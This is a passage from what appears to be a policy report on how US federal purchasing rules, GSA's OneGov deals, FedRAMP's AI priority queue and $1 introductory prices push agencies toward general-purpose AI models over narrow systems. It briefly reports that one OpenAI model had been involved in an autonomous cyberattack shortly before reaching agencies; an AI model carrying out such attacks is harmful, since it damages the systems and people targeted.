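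Vendors also bring narrow systems to agencies this way. GAO's other example is medical software with AI capabilities that VA ordered from a GSA schedule, probably its seizure detector. But general models seem better suited to being added to products without agencies asking for them. A software company can put the same model into products for maintenance, payroll and email, but would have to build a separate narrow system for each.

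In its purchasing memorandum, OMB warns agencies about vendors' unsolicited use of AI and asks them to consider requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI features. The memorandum doesn't cover common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. In deciding whether a product is exempt, an agency considers whether it is widely available to the public and has substantial purposes besides AI. An assistant included in ordinary office software could therefore be exempt, while a classifier that the agency buys separately would not be.

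### Asking for outcomes

More detail can make a requirement worse. A traditional statement of work sets out how the contractor must do the job. OMB strongly encourages agencies to use performance-based techniques instead, describing the result they want and letting vendors propose how to achieve it, because a statement of work can contain unnecessary or overly limiting requirements. If the benefits office asked for a classifier trained on its own past letters, for instance, it would exclude a general model that might sort letters more accurately.

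Fast-changing technology strengthens this argument. Anil Chaudhry, an AI adviser at the Transportation Department, said that market research from six months earlier "is no longer relevant by the time you write a contract", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Forces Agencies to Rethink Federal Procurement*. A specification based on the best product available during that research may exclude better ones released since.

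The choice of outcome can still favour one kind of system. Suppose the benefits office asks vendors to cut the time staff spend on correspondence by 20%. If sorting takes only a tenth of that time, even a perfect sorter can't reach the target, but a general assistant that also drafts replies and looks up rules might. If the office instead asks vendors to sort at least 99% of letters correctly, both kinds of system can compete, and the narrow one gets full credit for its accuracy. A demanding threshold tends to favour the narrow system if the office has plenty of labelled examples, and perhaps the general model if it has few.

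Outcome-based buying also needs good metrics, and the agency may lack the experts to write them. OMB suggests quality assurance surveillance plans, which set out how the agency will monitor a contractor's performance. An agency that struggles to define its metrics before the solicitation can negotiate them with the vendor as part of such a plan. But if the error rate becomes a metric only in those negotiations, it can't help a more accurate system win the competition. OMB also wants agencies to communicate "clear and specific requirements". An agency can do this and still buy by outcome if it specifies the result and leaves the method open.

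### Writing down the task first

An agency could correct much of the bias at this stage by writing a task statement and an error threshold before it begins market research. The benefits office's statement might be a single page that describes the letters, lists the 12 categories and specifies what happens to a letter that fits none of them. It would also record how often staff misfile letters now and which mistakes do the most harm. The office could then require a system to misfile no more than 1% of letters overall, with a stricter limit for letters that could stop a payment.

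The people who sort the letters could write most of this themselves. Data scientists are scarce, but one might need only a few days to check the sample and the threshold. The office should also choose a threshold it is able to test, since a threshold of 0.1% takes about ten times as many test cases as one of 1%.

OMB already tells agencies to convene a cross-functional team and identify foreseeable uses before market research, so the statement would fit into an existing step. If the office learns from vendors that its threshold is too strict or too lax, it can change the number, as long as it does so before it sees the offers and records why. The statement will probably remain valid longer than the market research, since models may change in six months while the letters and the harm from misfiling them stay much the same.

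Requiring a statement like this for every use of a general assistant would be excessive, since tasks such as rewording an email don't need an error threshold. An agency could require the statement only when staff want to rely on the assistant for work where mistakes have serious consequences, and then test the assistant on letters the office has kept back. If the assistant passes, the office may not need to buy anything.

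## Why existing contracts and security approvals favour general products

If the benefits office's assistant fails on the letters kept back for testing, the office will need to buy a sorter. It could order a product from the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalogue, or commission its own system. Ordering from the Schedule is usually much faster, but the catalogue includes only what companies already sell.

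### Ordering a product or commissioning one

The two routes differ at almost every step, as GAO describes them:

| Step | Order from the Schedule | New contract for a custom system |
|---|---|---|
| Find a seller | Search a catalogue of vendors that GSA has already approved | Research the market and publish a solicitation |
| Compete | The order counts as fully competitive if the agency follows the Schedule's procedures | Evaluate proposals and negotiate |
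| Set the price | Start from prices GSA has negotiated | Fix a price if the requirements are definite enough, or reimburse the vendor's costs |
| Set the terms | Work largely within the existing contract | Write terms for the job |
| Get the product | Switch on software that already exists | Wait for the vendor to build and test the system |

VA's leaders told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award. They attributed much of the delay to market research requirements and an approval process that can last a year, and said that at that pace agencies are no longer buying innovation. If the system is custom, the vendor still has to build it after the award.

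A long delay can make a less accurate product the sensible choice. Suppose a general model on the Schedule would misfile 2% of the office's 100,000 letters a year, the same as staff do now. A custom sorter would misfile only 1%, but would arrive two years later. The general model would save the minute that staff spend on each letter, or about 3,330 hours over those two years. After that, the custom sorter would save 500 hours a year more than the general model, because staff would have fewer errors to correct, and it would take almost seven years to catch up.

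An office that counts only hours should therefore buy the general model. Waiting might still be worthwhile if some of the extra 1,000 errors a year would stop people's benefits. The office could use the general model in the meantime. A narrow sorter with a 1% error rate that was already on the Schedule would be better than either.

### Does "commercial" mean "general"?

Federal agencies are supposed to buy products already sold on the open market, where possible, before commissioning custom ones. President Trump strengthened this rule, known as the commercial preference, in 2025. In March he ordered agencies to take steps to consolidate their purchasing in the General Services Administration (GSA). In April he told them to buy commercial products and services as far as practicable, and ordered an overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The overhaul is meant to keep only provisions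 that are required by statute or needed for purposes such as simplicity, effective purchasing and national security.

The interim FAR text generally requires agencies to buy commercial products when they can. Agencies must also use an existing government-wide contract if OMB's procurement policy office has made it mandatory, unless an exception applies.

None of these rules mentions general-purpose models, and commercial narrow systems benefit from them too. VA ordered its medical software with AI from a GSA schedule, and the Department of Homeland Security licensed its face-matching software through a fixed-price order. The rules mainly disadvantage systems that nobody sells yet. Companies have little reason to develop a tool in advance if only one agency is likely to buy it, whereas a general model is already on sale and can at least attempt the job. For unusual tasks, a preference for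 commercial products will therefore often favour general models.

OMB's July 2025 memorandum on consolidation comes closer to favouring general products directly. It describes the purchases best suited to consolidation as simple, easy to standardise and "mission agnostic", and as needing little involvement from the agency. An office assistant fits this description much better than SoKat, VA's suicide-risk tool. But OMB also accepts custom contracts for specific needs that require close involvement, and VA bought SoKat through such a contract after considering what was on the Schedule.

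OneGov, GSA's programme of government-wide deals, favours widely used products more strongly. In its *End of Year OneGov Update*, GSA ranks the companies it will approach in four tiers. The top tier is for software and cloud companies with more than $500 million a year in federal sales and a presence in all 24 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act. Even the lowest tier requires at least $10 million in annual federal sales and a presence in five agencies. GSA also wants offers of "broadly used products and services", so a company that only assesses disaster damage for FEMA would struggle to qualify.

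GSA seems to have made an exception to these thresholds for general AI products. By the end of 2025 it had signed deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity, which were probably selling far less than $500 million a year to the government. FedScoop reported that GSA approved ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the Schedule in August, days before it announced $1 deals with OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the other OneGov products do fairly specific jobs, though, such as Docusign's software for electronic signatures.

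### FEMA's hazard-planning tool

FEMA gave up a useful contract term to quickly buy its generative tool for drafting hazard mitigation plans. Officials told GAO that awarding a new contract for their specific requirements would have made them miss key deadlines. They ordered through the Schedule instead, but the existing contract limited which AI terms they could add, so they couldn't require the vendor to run tests after the award to improve the planning features. FEMA has since retired the tool, and GAO does not attribute the retirement to the missing tests.

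This is GAO's clearest example of a fast route making a system harder to verify. FEMA could presumably still have asked its own planners to score a sample of drafts, but it couldn't require the vendor to do the work. The same contract would have limited FEMA's rights over a narrow system too.

A new contract might not have solved the problem, since the agency has to know which terms to ask for. VA's benefits-claims team found its department's standard AI contract language outdated and had to develop stronger security terms. Officials at several agencies told GAO they wanted vetted terms they could reuse. In October 2026 GSA issued an AI purchasing policy for new contracts that buyers can use immediately, before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Shared terms like these could make the fast route safer if they include a right to testing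 after award.

### The Pentagon's four agreements

In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with four AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million, to speed up its adoption of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s GSA seals major Google contract offering Gemini AI to agencies* names the companies as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all best known for general-purpose models. The department can spend up to $800 million under the agreements, but the ceilings don't show how much it has spent.

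The department used other transaction agreements, which mostly fall outside the FAR. Congress lets the department use them for research, prototypes and follow-on production, partly to attract companies that don't usually sell to the government. These agreements could suit a small company developing a new narrow system just as well. Some agencies don't have this option. The Department of Homeland Security's authority to use them lapsed in October 2024, and officials were still trying to restore it a year later.

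These agreements are fairly weak evidence that purchasing rules push agencies toward general models. The department chose four general-model companies under a type of agreement that gave it unusual freedom, which suggests it simply wanted their models. But GAO has found that other transaction agreements can reduce accountability and transparency, because they don't always include the FAR's standard protections and officials have to decide which ones to add. A Pentagon buyer could negotiate the right to testing that FEMA lacked, but could also forget to include it.

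### FedRAMP's priority queue

An agency usually needs a security assessment before it can use a cloud service. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which GSA runs, assesses a service once so that many agencies can reuse the result. Each agency still decides whether to authorize its own use.

On August 18, 2025, FedRAMP (2025) began giving priority to AI services that offer "conversational AI engines designed for routine and repeated use by federal workers". The council of federal chief information officers (CIOs) had urgently requested this six days earlier, according to GSA. A service must meet all five of these criteria:

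- It has features that large organisations need, including single sign-on, automated account management, access controls based on users' roles, and real-time analytics.
- It guarantees to separate and protect customers' data. Anything a model learns from a customer's data stays in that customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise.
- At least five of the 24 CFO Act agencies want it, or the CIO Council has specifically recommended it.
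- Agencies can buy it through the Multiple Award Schedule.
- It can meet the requirements of FedRAMP 20x, a newer and more automated review, within two months of joining the queue.

A seizure detector would be ineligible before anyone applied the five criteria, because it isn't a conversational engine. Even if FedRAMP dropped that condition, demand would still be a problem. For example, a tool for reading veterans' medical scans might be extremely useful to VA but of no interest to four other large agencies. The CIO Council could recommend it anyway, but Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* quotes Greg Barbaccia, the federal CIO, as saying the council aims to prioritise the technology that "agencies need and want most".

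Priority was valuable at a time when FedRAMP's staff had fallen from 80 to 28 and GSA acknowledged that the focus on AI would affect the timelines of its other projects. Priority services could apply without a deadline and got extra help before and after their review. Companies using the ordinary route had to compete for places in the next pilot, which FedRAMP's *The Work Continues* (2025) capped at 10 general participants. In December, FedRAMP (2025) announced that it would act as the assessor for the first three priority services, which it had never done before. Its staff also planned to meet with agencies to go through the results.

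More specialised products could still get approval. The first three services in that pilot handled streaming data, staff training and security compliance. FedRAMP had also cleared its backlog by September 2025, so companies outside the queue didn't necessarily face a long wait.

### Who got in, and whether the rule still stands

FedRAMP has publicly named only one priority service, OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, which it added to the list on September 2, 2025. OpenAI planned to complete its first authorization by early November. In December FedRAMP's director wrote that three services had met the criteria and would probably finish in January 2026. He didn't name them, and the public list still showed only ChatGPT Enterprise in June. The other two may have been Gemini and Perplexity, which both had certifications by November 2026.

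FedRAMP's AI priority rule appears to be still in force. As of November 16, 2026, FedRAMP's dated record of changes to its website and rules had no entry ending it. The record does show the removal of an earlier priority scheme in January 2025, so it would probably also show the end of this one. Under the earlier scheme, GSA expected to prioritise up to twelve AI services, starting with generative AI, according to GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024). The preference for generative AI therefore began before the current administration, although services prioritised under the earlier scheme went through the normal review after an accelerated start.

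The FedRAMP queue probably matters less now than it did in 2025. FedRAMP opened its 20x process to ordinary applicants in the summer of 2026, and vendors no longer need an agency to sponsor them first. GSA had promised this change for AI services in *AI in action* (2025). The change should particularly help small companies that have no federal customer yet.

Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that nearly 100 products had begun the process by November. Perplexity was the first to earn a full certification at the level closest to the old "moderate" one. Flock Safety, known for its licence-plate cameras, and Filevine, which makes software for legal work, had pilot certifications, as did Gemini and ChatGPT. Some of Anthropic's products were still going through the process. Leading general-model companies evidently weren't guaranteed early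 certification, and narrower vendors could get certified without the queue.

General products would still have an advantage if FedRAMP abolished the queue, because one approval can support many uses. Suppose it costs a vendor $1 million to get a product approved. That is $5 per user for an assistant with 200,000 federal users, but $20,000 per user for a letter sorter with 50. The sorter's vendor would have to charge much more per user or hope that other agencies had similar letters.

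Agencies can also get new models through a service that is already approved. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached agencies in August 2026 through ChatGPT Enterprise, which was already authorized. This was only weeks after one of the models had been involved in an autonomous cyberattack. A vendor of narrow systems can also update an approved product, but a separate product for another task may need its own review.

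Some narrow systems can avoid this cost. FedRAMP covers cloud services, so an agency that runs a simple statistical formula on its own computers doesn't need a FedRAMP assessment. An official must still accept the security risk.

### Secure is not the same as accurate

FedRAMP assesses information security. None of the five priority criteria covers how often a service answers correctly, so an assistant could pass the review and still misfile 10% of the benefits office's letters. The director made clear in the December letter that agencies have to assess these services for their own use cases.

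The difference matters because federal law encourages agencies to accept FedRAMP's existing assessments instead of repeating them. This makes sense for security, since much of the protection around a cloud service is the same for every customer. But accuracy depends on the task, so good results at one agency may be weak evidence of how a product will perform at another. An official who sees that a product has government approval could easily assume that someone has tested its answers too, especially when GSA says priority reviews are meant to get "trusted AI tools" into use. Whether this has led any agency to skip validation is unknown.

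### The case for shared routes

Shared contracts and security reviews have real benefits. They let an agency with an urgent need buy something in time to be useful. They also give the government more bargaining power because GSA can negotiate as one large buyer. GSA reports OneGov discounts of up to 90%. One thorough security review is probably better than 24 hurried ones, especially for agencies with few security staff. A GSA official quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies’ AI adoption, GSA official says* (2026) wanted AI to look ordinary enough that procurement staff wouldn't put off buying it.

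The security argument depends on how reliable the reviews are. Dudley (2026) reports in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* that FedRAMP was an early target of the administration's cuts, and that cloud companies pay the assessors who check their security claims. FedRAMP avoided this conflict of interest when it assessed the first three priority services itself, but it was also trying to persuade agencies to adopt them, which gave it a different reason to want them to pass.

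Smaller companies are starting to use the shared routes to federal buyers. In October 2026 (US)AI, a Maryland firm unrelated to GSA's USAi platform, became the first small business to sign a direct OneGov contract (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). The contract offers agencies discounted licences and pilots until the end of September 2028. The firm's main product, Archangel, monitors cybersecurity and compliance, and runs on a platform that already has FedRAMP High authorization, according to its distributor, Carahsoft (2026). In July GSA had also made a deal with CORAS, which sells decision-management software (Washington Technology, 2026, *GSA strikes new OneGov deal with CORAS*).

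The (US)AI contract is good evidence that a company doesn't have to be large or sell a general chatbot to get a OneGov deal. But the contract came 18 months after the programme began, and it covers cybersecurity, which every agency needs. It is much weaker evidence that a company could get a deal for a tool that serves a single agency's mission.

### Opening the routes to narrow tools

GSA could organise AI products on the Schedule by task, with categories such as sorting documents, matching faces and assessing damage in photographs. The benefits office would then find specialised document sorters listed next to the general assistants. If GSA also required every vendor in these categories to accept testing after award, a buyer in FEMA's position wouldn't have to choose between meeting its deadline and having the vendor test the product.

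FedRAMP could open its priority queue to any AI service and accept either demand from five agencies or strong need at one. The single agency could show its need with the short task statement and error threshold it should already have written. FedRAMP couldn't give priority to every narrow tool, because it has a small staff and approving a narrow tool will usually help fewer people. It could reserve perhaps three in every ten places for narrow tools with high-impact uses, where a more accurate system could prevent serious harm.

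Agencies would still need evidence that these tools work. The Commerce Department's National AI Center plans to work with GSA on evaluating AI for government use (Smith, 2026, *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers*). If the centre tested general and narrow products on the same cases and published the results for specific tasks, a little-known vendor could show that its product was better without first winning customers at five agencies.

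## Introductory prices and the costs a budget leaves out

If the benefits office finds a specialised letter sorter on the Schedule, its manager still has to explain why the office should pay for it when a general assistant costs almost nothing. Many federal managers could have faced this problem from August 2025, when the largest AI companies were offering their models to whole agencies for a dollar or less.

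### From a dollar a year to paying by use

On August 6, 2025, GSA (2025) announced that each agency could buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. Six days later it announced the same price for Claude and opened the offer to Congress and the courts. Google then offered Gemini for 47 cents, according to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025). xAI offered 18 months of its Grok models for 42 cents. Prices seemed to drop with each deal as the companies undercut one another, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*.

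Most of these prices are per agency, so a department with 100,000 staff pays the same as one with 100. GSA later listed Claude at $1 per user. At that price, an agency with 10,000 users would pay $10,000 instead of $1, which is still very little for a year of software.

Vendors of more specialised products also offered discounts, but not on this scale. In August 2026 GSA's *OneGov IT* listed up to 43% off ID.me's identity checks, 65% off Tenable's cloud security software and 70% off Docusign's electronic signatures. Even with 70% off, a manager still has to budget for the remaining 30%. A company with a few dozen customers could hardly afford to give its product away for a year.

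Cheap, ready-made offers can also change what officials look for. Brian Peltier, deputy chief information officer at the Social Security Administration, told a conference that agencies would have to consider "not just what do we want, but what's out there on that marketplace". He was praising OneGov's speed and didn't describe any purchase that the program had changed.

The introductory prices began to run out in 2026:

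| Product | Introductory price | Last day at that price | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | September 30, 2026 | 50% off usage until December 31, 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per agency, later listed as $1 per user | October 31, 2026 | 40% off usage |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | February 28, 2027 | No new price by mid-November 2026 |
| Grok | $0.42 per organisation | March 14, 2027 | Not yet due |
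| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | March 31, 2027 | Not yet due |

Claude's offer was originally due to end on August 10, 2026, according to Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative*. GSA later listed September 30 as the end date, and Will (2026) reported the final extension in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*. Google has extended its Gemini deal twice, most recently from November 15, according to Will (2026) in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

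Agencies had little public warning of what they would pay next. GSA announced OpenAI's new terms 20 days before the old price ended, and Anthropic's four days before. It posted Google's second extension two days after the previous deal had expired. GSA may have told agencies more in private, but an office that adopted one of these assistants in 2025 could still only have guessed its second-year cost.

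OpenAI's new agreement took effect on October 1, 2026, and lasts 27 months. Agencies pay by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. According to GSA, they get half off the usual token price, with no access fee and no minimum order. OpenAI is also waiving its licence fee of $15 per user per month (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic's new deal also charges for usage and requires no minimum purchase.

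Paying by use suits an agency whose staff rarely open the tool, but it makes the bill harder to predict. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) cites the research firm Gartner as saying that vendors don't make clear how they count and bill tokens. Forrester, another research firm, warns that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost.

The benefits office could budget more easily for a confined deployment than for a general assistant, because it knows roughly how many letters it receives each year and how long they are. The new prices may therefore encourage agencies to confine general models. Nicolas Chaillan, chief executive of the AI company Ask Sage, said the original $1 deals with OpenAI and Anthropic covered only the companies' chat interfaces, and that agencies would have to pay regular fees for access to the secure models.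 If he was right, the promotion subsidised open-ended chat, which is the hardest use to verify, and gave no discount to an office that wanted to build a letter sorter.

### $1.4 billion compared with what?

GSA says OneGov has saved the government about $1.68 billion, of which about $1.4 billion comes from AI deals that have expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. The AI savings come to about $400 per employee. GSA gave no baseline for the savings when it announced them.

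The amount is close to the price of one commercial licence per person. In *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals*, Bell summarises Ask Sage's argument that commercial AI platforms typically cost $20 to $35 per user per month, or $240 to $420 a year. GSA may have counted a full-price licence for every employee who gained access, but it could have reached a similar total in other ways.

Full-price licences for everyone would be a fair baseline only if agencies would otherwise have bought that many. That seems unlikely, since GSA expected most employees to make little use of USAi. If agencies would have bought licences for a quarter of these employees, the saving would be $350 million. The saving also depends on the assumed price. At OpenAI's $15 a month, a year's licences for all 3.5 million people would have cost $630 million.

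Any saving calculated this way is the difference between two prices for the same general model. It doesn't show whether a narrow system would have cost less for a particular job, or how many hours staff spent checking the model's answers.

### Buying-in

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *3.501-1 Definition* (2026) describes buying-in as offering a price below expected costs while expecting to recover the loss later. The vendor might do this by increasing the contract's value after award, for instance through overpriced changes, or by winning follow-on contracts at "artificially high prices".

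The rules don't prohibit buying-in. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *3.501-2 General* (2026), the contracting officer must keep the vendor from recovering its losses through change orders or follow-on contracts subject to cost analysis, in which officials examine the vendor's individual costs. The government should also seek a price commitment that covers as much of the programme as practical, using a multiyear contract or options that the vendor prices in advance. According to the law firm Schwabe, the regulation's overhaul made only minimal deletions to this part of the rules.

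A price of $1 for a whole agency is almost certainly below the cost of serving it. It is harder to tell whether the deals meet the rest of the definition, because that depends on what each company expected. A company might accept a year of losses because it hopes to charge its normal price later, and a normal price isn't artificially high. The officer's duty over follow-on contracts may not help much, because agencies generally judge commercial products by comparing prices, without analysing the vendor's costs.

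Jessica Tillipman, associate dean for government procurement law studies at George Washington University, argued in a March 2026 paper that these token prices work as loss leaders, which shops use to bring in customers who will then buy other things. Agencies sign up for the cheap first year, build their work around the product, and then negotiate the next price from a weaker position. She wrote that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal", according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*.

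Tillipman also noted that the companies had not published most of their renewal terms. FedScoop found a few on Carahsoft's website in August 2026. Google's customers would have to renew at a price per user, OpenAI's price would depend on the number of users, and Anthropic gave no terms.

The first renewals only partly support her prediction. Agencies now pay far more than $1 if they use the models heavily, but prices discounted by 40% and 50% don't look artificially high. The companies also have to compete with one another, and Google was still charging 47 cents in November. But GSA advertises savings of 70% to 90% on OneGov software, so OpenAI and Anthropic gave it less than its usual headline discount. Without knowing what GSA would have obtained if nobody had used the products for a year, it is hard to tell how much bargaining power agencies lost.

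### Ask Sage's protests

On August 15, 2025, Ask Sage protested the $1 deals to GAO, which hears bidders' complaints about federal contracts. Chaillan, a former Air Force chief software officer, objected that the deals gave "no clear understanding of year two, three, four or five". Ask Sage argued that the prices broke commercial pricing rules, avoided competition and would lead to vendor lock-in, and that the products didn't meet federal security requirements. It soon protested the Gemini deal on the same basic grounds, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025). Ask Sage sells its own generative AI to agencies, so it had a commercial interest in stopping the offers.

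GAO dismissed the ChatGPT and Claude protests on December 18, 2025, without deciding whether the prices were lawful. GSA had added the $1 ChatGPT offer by changing the price list in Carahsoft's existing Schedule contract. In its ChatGPT decision, *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), GAO said it generally doesn't review changes to contracts already awarded. It makes an exception when a change goes beyond the contract's original scope, but only a company that has bid or could bid for the contract itself can use that exception. Ask Sage couldn't use it because it was a supplier that sold through Carahsoft. GAO used nearly identical reasoning in its Claude decision, also called *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025).

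Chaillan blamed "exploitative loopholes" and said the deals guaranteed that the government would waste billions of dollars, according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025). The dismissals neither support nor refute his claims, but they show how hard it is for a competitor to challenge such a price. A small company selling a narrow system through a reseller would have faced the same obstacles.

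### The case for nearly free trials

Laura Stanton, who was acting head of GSA's Federal Acquisition Service, said GSA launched the deals because agencies wanted to try new technology "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". Trying a product first is often sensible. In the promotional year, the benefits office could have tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on its 299 letters for $2.47 in fees. Marking all three sets of answers, at ten minutes per answer, would have taken about 150 hours, so nearly all of the cost would have been staff time.

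Stanton's argument is strongest for an agency that runs such a test and is free to drop the model afterwards. The new agreements set no minimum spend, so an agency can stop using a model without paying for unused licences, though moving established work elsewhere may still be difficult. But an office that tries three general models and no narrow system learns which general model it prefers, not whether a narrow system would suit it better.

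A trial can also help an agency negotiate. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he expected vendors to base renewal prices on usage during the promotion and to be open about their costs. Usage records would help agencies avoid paying for licences that nobody needs. But vendors can see the same records and tell which agencies have come to rely on their products.

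### What the licence doesn't cover

Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the Transportation Department, said he would have welcomed the cheap deals if the vendors had also paid for integration, the work of connecting a product to an agency's own systems. Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, replied that an agency would have to pay for integration even if it bought the licence at full price. She is right that the discount doesn't create this cost, but the discount can still mislead a buyer who compares products by licence fees alone.

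Staff time is also easy to overlook. Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, points to the time federal workers spend on training, oversight and correcting AI's mistakes. Narrow systems require all three too, but the amounts may differ.

Staff on Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build shared AI infrastructure, told GAO that buyers often count the cost of training a model but forget the computing needed to run it for years. The USAi team was testing new model versions partly to see whether they justified their "often much higher prices".

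### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented and are in thousands of dollars a year. An agency wants to use AI for k tasks. It can buy one general model for all of them or a separate narrow system for each.

| Cost | General model | Narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 100 in all | 150 per task |
| Licence | 500 in all | 60 per task |
| Validation | 120 per task | 40 per task |
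| Expected cost of errors | 100 per task | 30 per task |

Validation costs more for the general model because the agency has to retest every task when the vendor updates it. The total costs are:

General model: 600 + 220k

Narrow systems: 280k

If the agency counts only purchase and licence, the general model costs 600 a year and the narrow systems cost 210 per task, so the general model is cheaper for three or more tasks. If it counts everything, the two options cost the same at ten tasks, at 2,800 each. An agency with three to nine tasks would therefore choose the more expensive option if it counted only purchase and licence. With five tasks, it would think it was saving 450 a year when it was spending 300 more.

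A promotion might cut the general model's licence fee to almost nothing. The general model would then be cheaper even for one task on purchase and licence costs alone, and cheaper for two or more tasks once all costs are included. It would therefore be the better buy for almost any agency in this example while the promotion lasted.

An agency with five tasks spends 200 less than it would on narrow systems in the promotional year, then 300 more in each year at full price. By the end of the first full-price year, it is 100 worse off overall. The agency should still take the offer if it can switch cheaply when the promotion ends.

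If the vendor charges for usage, at 50 per task instead of a flat licence of 500, the general model looks cheaper from the first task. When the agency counts all costs, though, the two options still don't cost the same until ten tasks. Without a large upfront fee, an agency with one or two tasks has less reason to compare them, even though narrow systems would cost it less.

These results depend heavily on how many mistakes the general model makes. If its errors cost 30 per task, the same as the narrow systems', it is cheaper with five or more tasks instead of breaking even at ten. If they cost 160 or more per task, it isn't cheaper at the full licence price for any number of tasks.

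The figure of ten tasks is specific to this example. The general model has an advantage because one fee covers every task, but the agency still has to pay for validation and errors on each one. A budget that counts only the fee will tend to favour the general model whenever validation and errors cost more for it than for narrow systems.

### Narrow systems can be expensive too

The Army considered using AI to improve targeting in its XM-30 infantry combat vehicle, and received proposals with licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year. Officials told GAO that the fees would have totalled more than $500 million a year, on top of the price of the vehicles. They rejected the proposals and are looking for a cheaper way to license the technology.

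As the Army's case shows, a narrow system is not always the economical choice. A company that sells specialised military software has few possible customers and perhaps few competitors, so it may charge each customer a high price. In the invented example, raising the narrow systems' licence fee from 60 to 120 per task would lower the break-even point from ten tasks to five.

The proposal shows the value of knowing the full price before committing. The Army could multiply the annual fee by the number of vehicles and refuse, but an agency that accepted a $1 assistant in 2025 couldn't do the same calculation because it had no second-year price. The proposal doesn't show that a general model would have been cheaper, since a general chatbot couldn't simply replace the Army's targeting system.

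### Pricing the years after the promotion

GSA could require any vendor that offers an introductory price through OneGov to commit to a maximum price for at least the following two years. Tillipman has proposed requiring participating vendors to commit to binding prices after the promotion and to disclose the terms publicly. Purchasing rules already recommend options with prices set in advance, so GSA could probably do this without a new law. A maximum would be better than a fixed price because agencies could still pay less if AI became cheaper.

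OpenAI's current agreement guarantees agencies a 50% discount until the end of 2028, but GSA mentioned no limit on the list price when it announced the deal. If OpenAI doubled its list price, agencies would pay what other customers pay now.

Some vendors would respond to a price commitment by offering smaller discounts, and agencies would lose some cheap trials. GSA could exempt short trials with a limited number of users. CORAS already offers optional 90-day pilots through OneGov.

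Agencies should also include the costs of validation and errors when they compare products. OMB already asks for something similar when agencies review a system in use. Agencies could estimate these costs before buying and list them as an evaluation factor in the solicitation.

For a simple task, the estimate needn't take long. If the benefits office tests four versions of a letter sorter a year, each on 299 letters, marking the answers will take about 200 hours. That would cost far less than the $120,000 in the invented example, though a medical task that needed doctors to mark the answers could cost much more. The office can estimate the cost of errors from the 30 minutes it takes to correct a misfiled letter, and add the harm from delayed benefits separately.

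The comparison should cover at least three years, so that the result doesn't depend on one year of promotional pricing. If a vendor won't commit to a price for the second and third years, the office should use the vendor's full commercial price.

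## Which products must be tested, reported and reviewed

Agencies are more likely to spend money on validation when a rule requires it, and federal rules require more of some products than of others. Suppose the benefits office also has examiners who decide claims and spend hours reading each file. AI could shorten the reading in three ways. A contractor could build a custom classifier that marks each claim as routine or complex. Examiners could paste files into a general chatbot and ask for summaries. Or the office could turn on a feature in its existing word processor that puts a short summary at the top of every document.

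All three could hurt claimants. If the classifier marks a difficult claim as routine, or a summary leaves out a doctor's letter, an examiner may refuse someone who qualifies. But the office's duties depend partly on which product it chooses:

| Rule | Custom classifier | General chatbot | Feature in office software |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB's purchasing memorandum (M-25-22) | Applies | Applies | Probably doesn't apply |
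| Uses to identify before buying | One or two | An open-ended list | None, if exempt |
| Yearly inventory of AI uses | Probably its own entry | Shared entries for common uses | Shared entries for common uses |
| Inventory, if the use is high-impact | Its own entry | Its own entry | Its own entry |
| GSA's clause on language models | Doesn't apply, unless a language model does the sorting | Applies | Applies if the language model is a material feature |

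### The exemption for office software

A word processor's summary feature probably falls under M-25-22's exemption for common commercial products with embedded AI. If people used the software mainly for its AI, the memorandum would probably apply. OMB doesn't explain how to treat an AI add-on sold separately for an office suite. An agency that treats the add-on as the product would have to follow the memorandum, while one that treats the whole suite as the product could claim the exemption.

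An exemption of this kind is hard to avoid, since no agency could formally test every spell-checker. But it covers a product regardless of how staff use it, and the harm depends on that use. A tool that summarizes documents can hardly hurt anyone when staff use it on the office's travel policy, but it might leave out the one page that matters in a disability claim.

OMB also excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally. If the office paid a company to prepare claims and the company's staff chose to summarise them with a chatbot, M-25-22 wouldn't cover the chatbot unless the contract called for AI.

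### Listing the foreseeable uses

For the other two products, the office must identify "reasonably foreseeable use cases" and judge, as far as practicable, whether any is likely to be high-impact. The classifier has few such uses. It sorts claims, and a manager might also use the labels to assign work. Examiners could use the chatbot to summarise files, translate evidence, look up eligibility rules or draft refusal letters, and they could also ask it whether a claimant qualifies. OMB doesn't explain where a list like this should stop.

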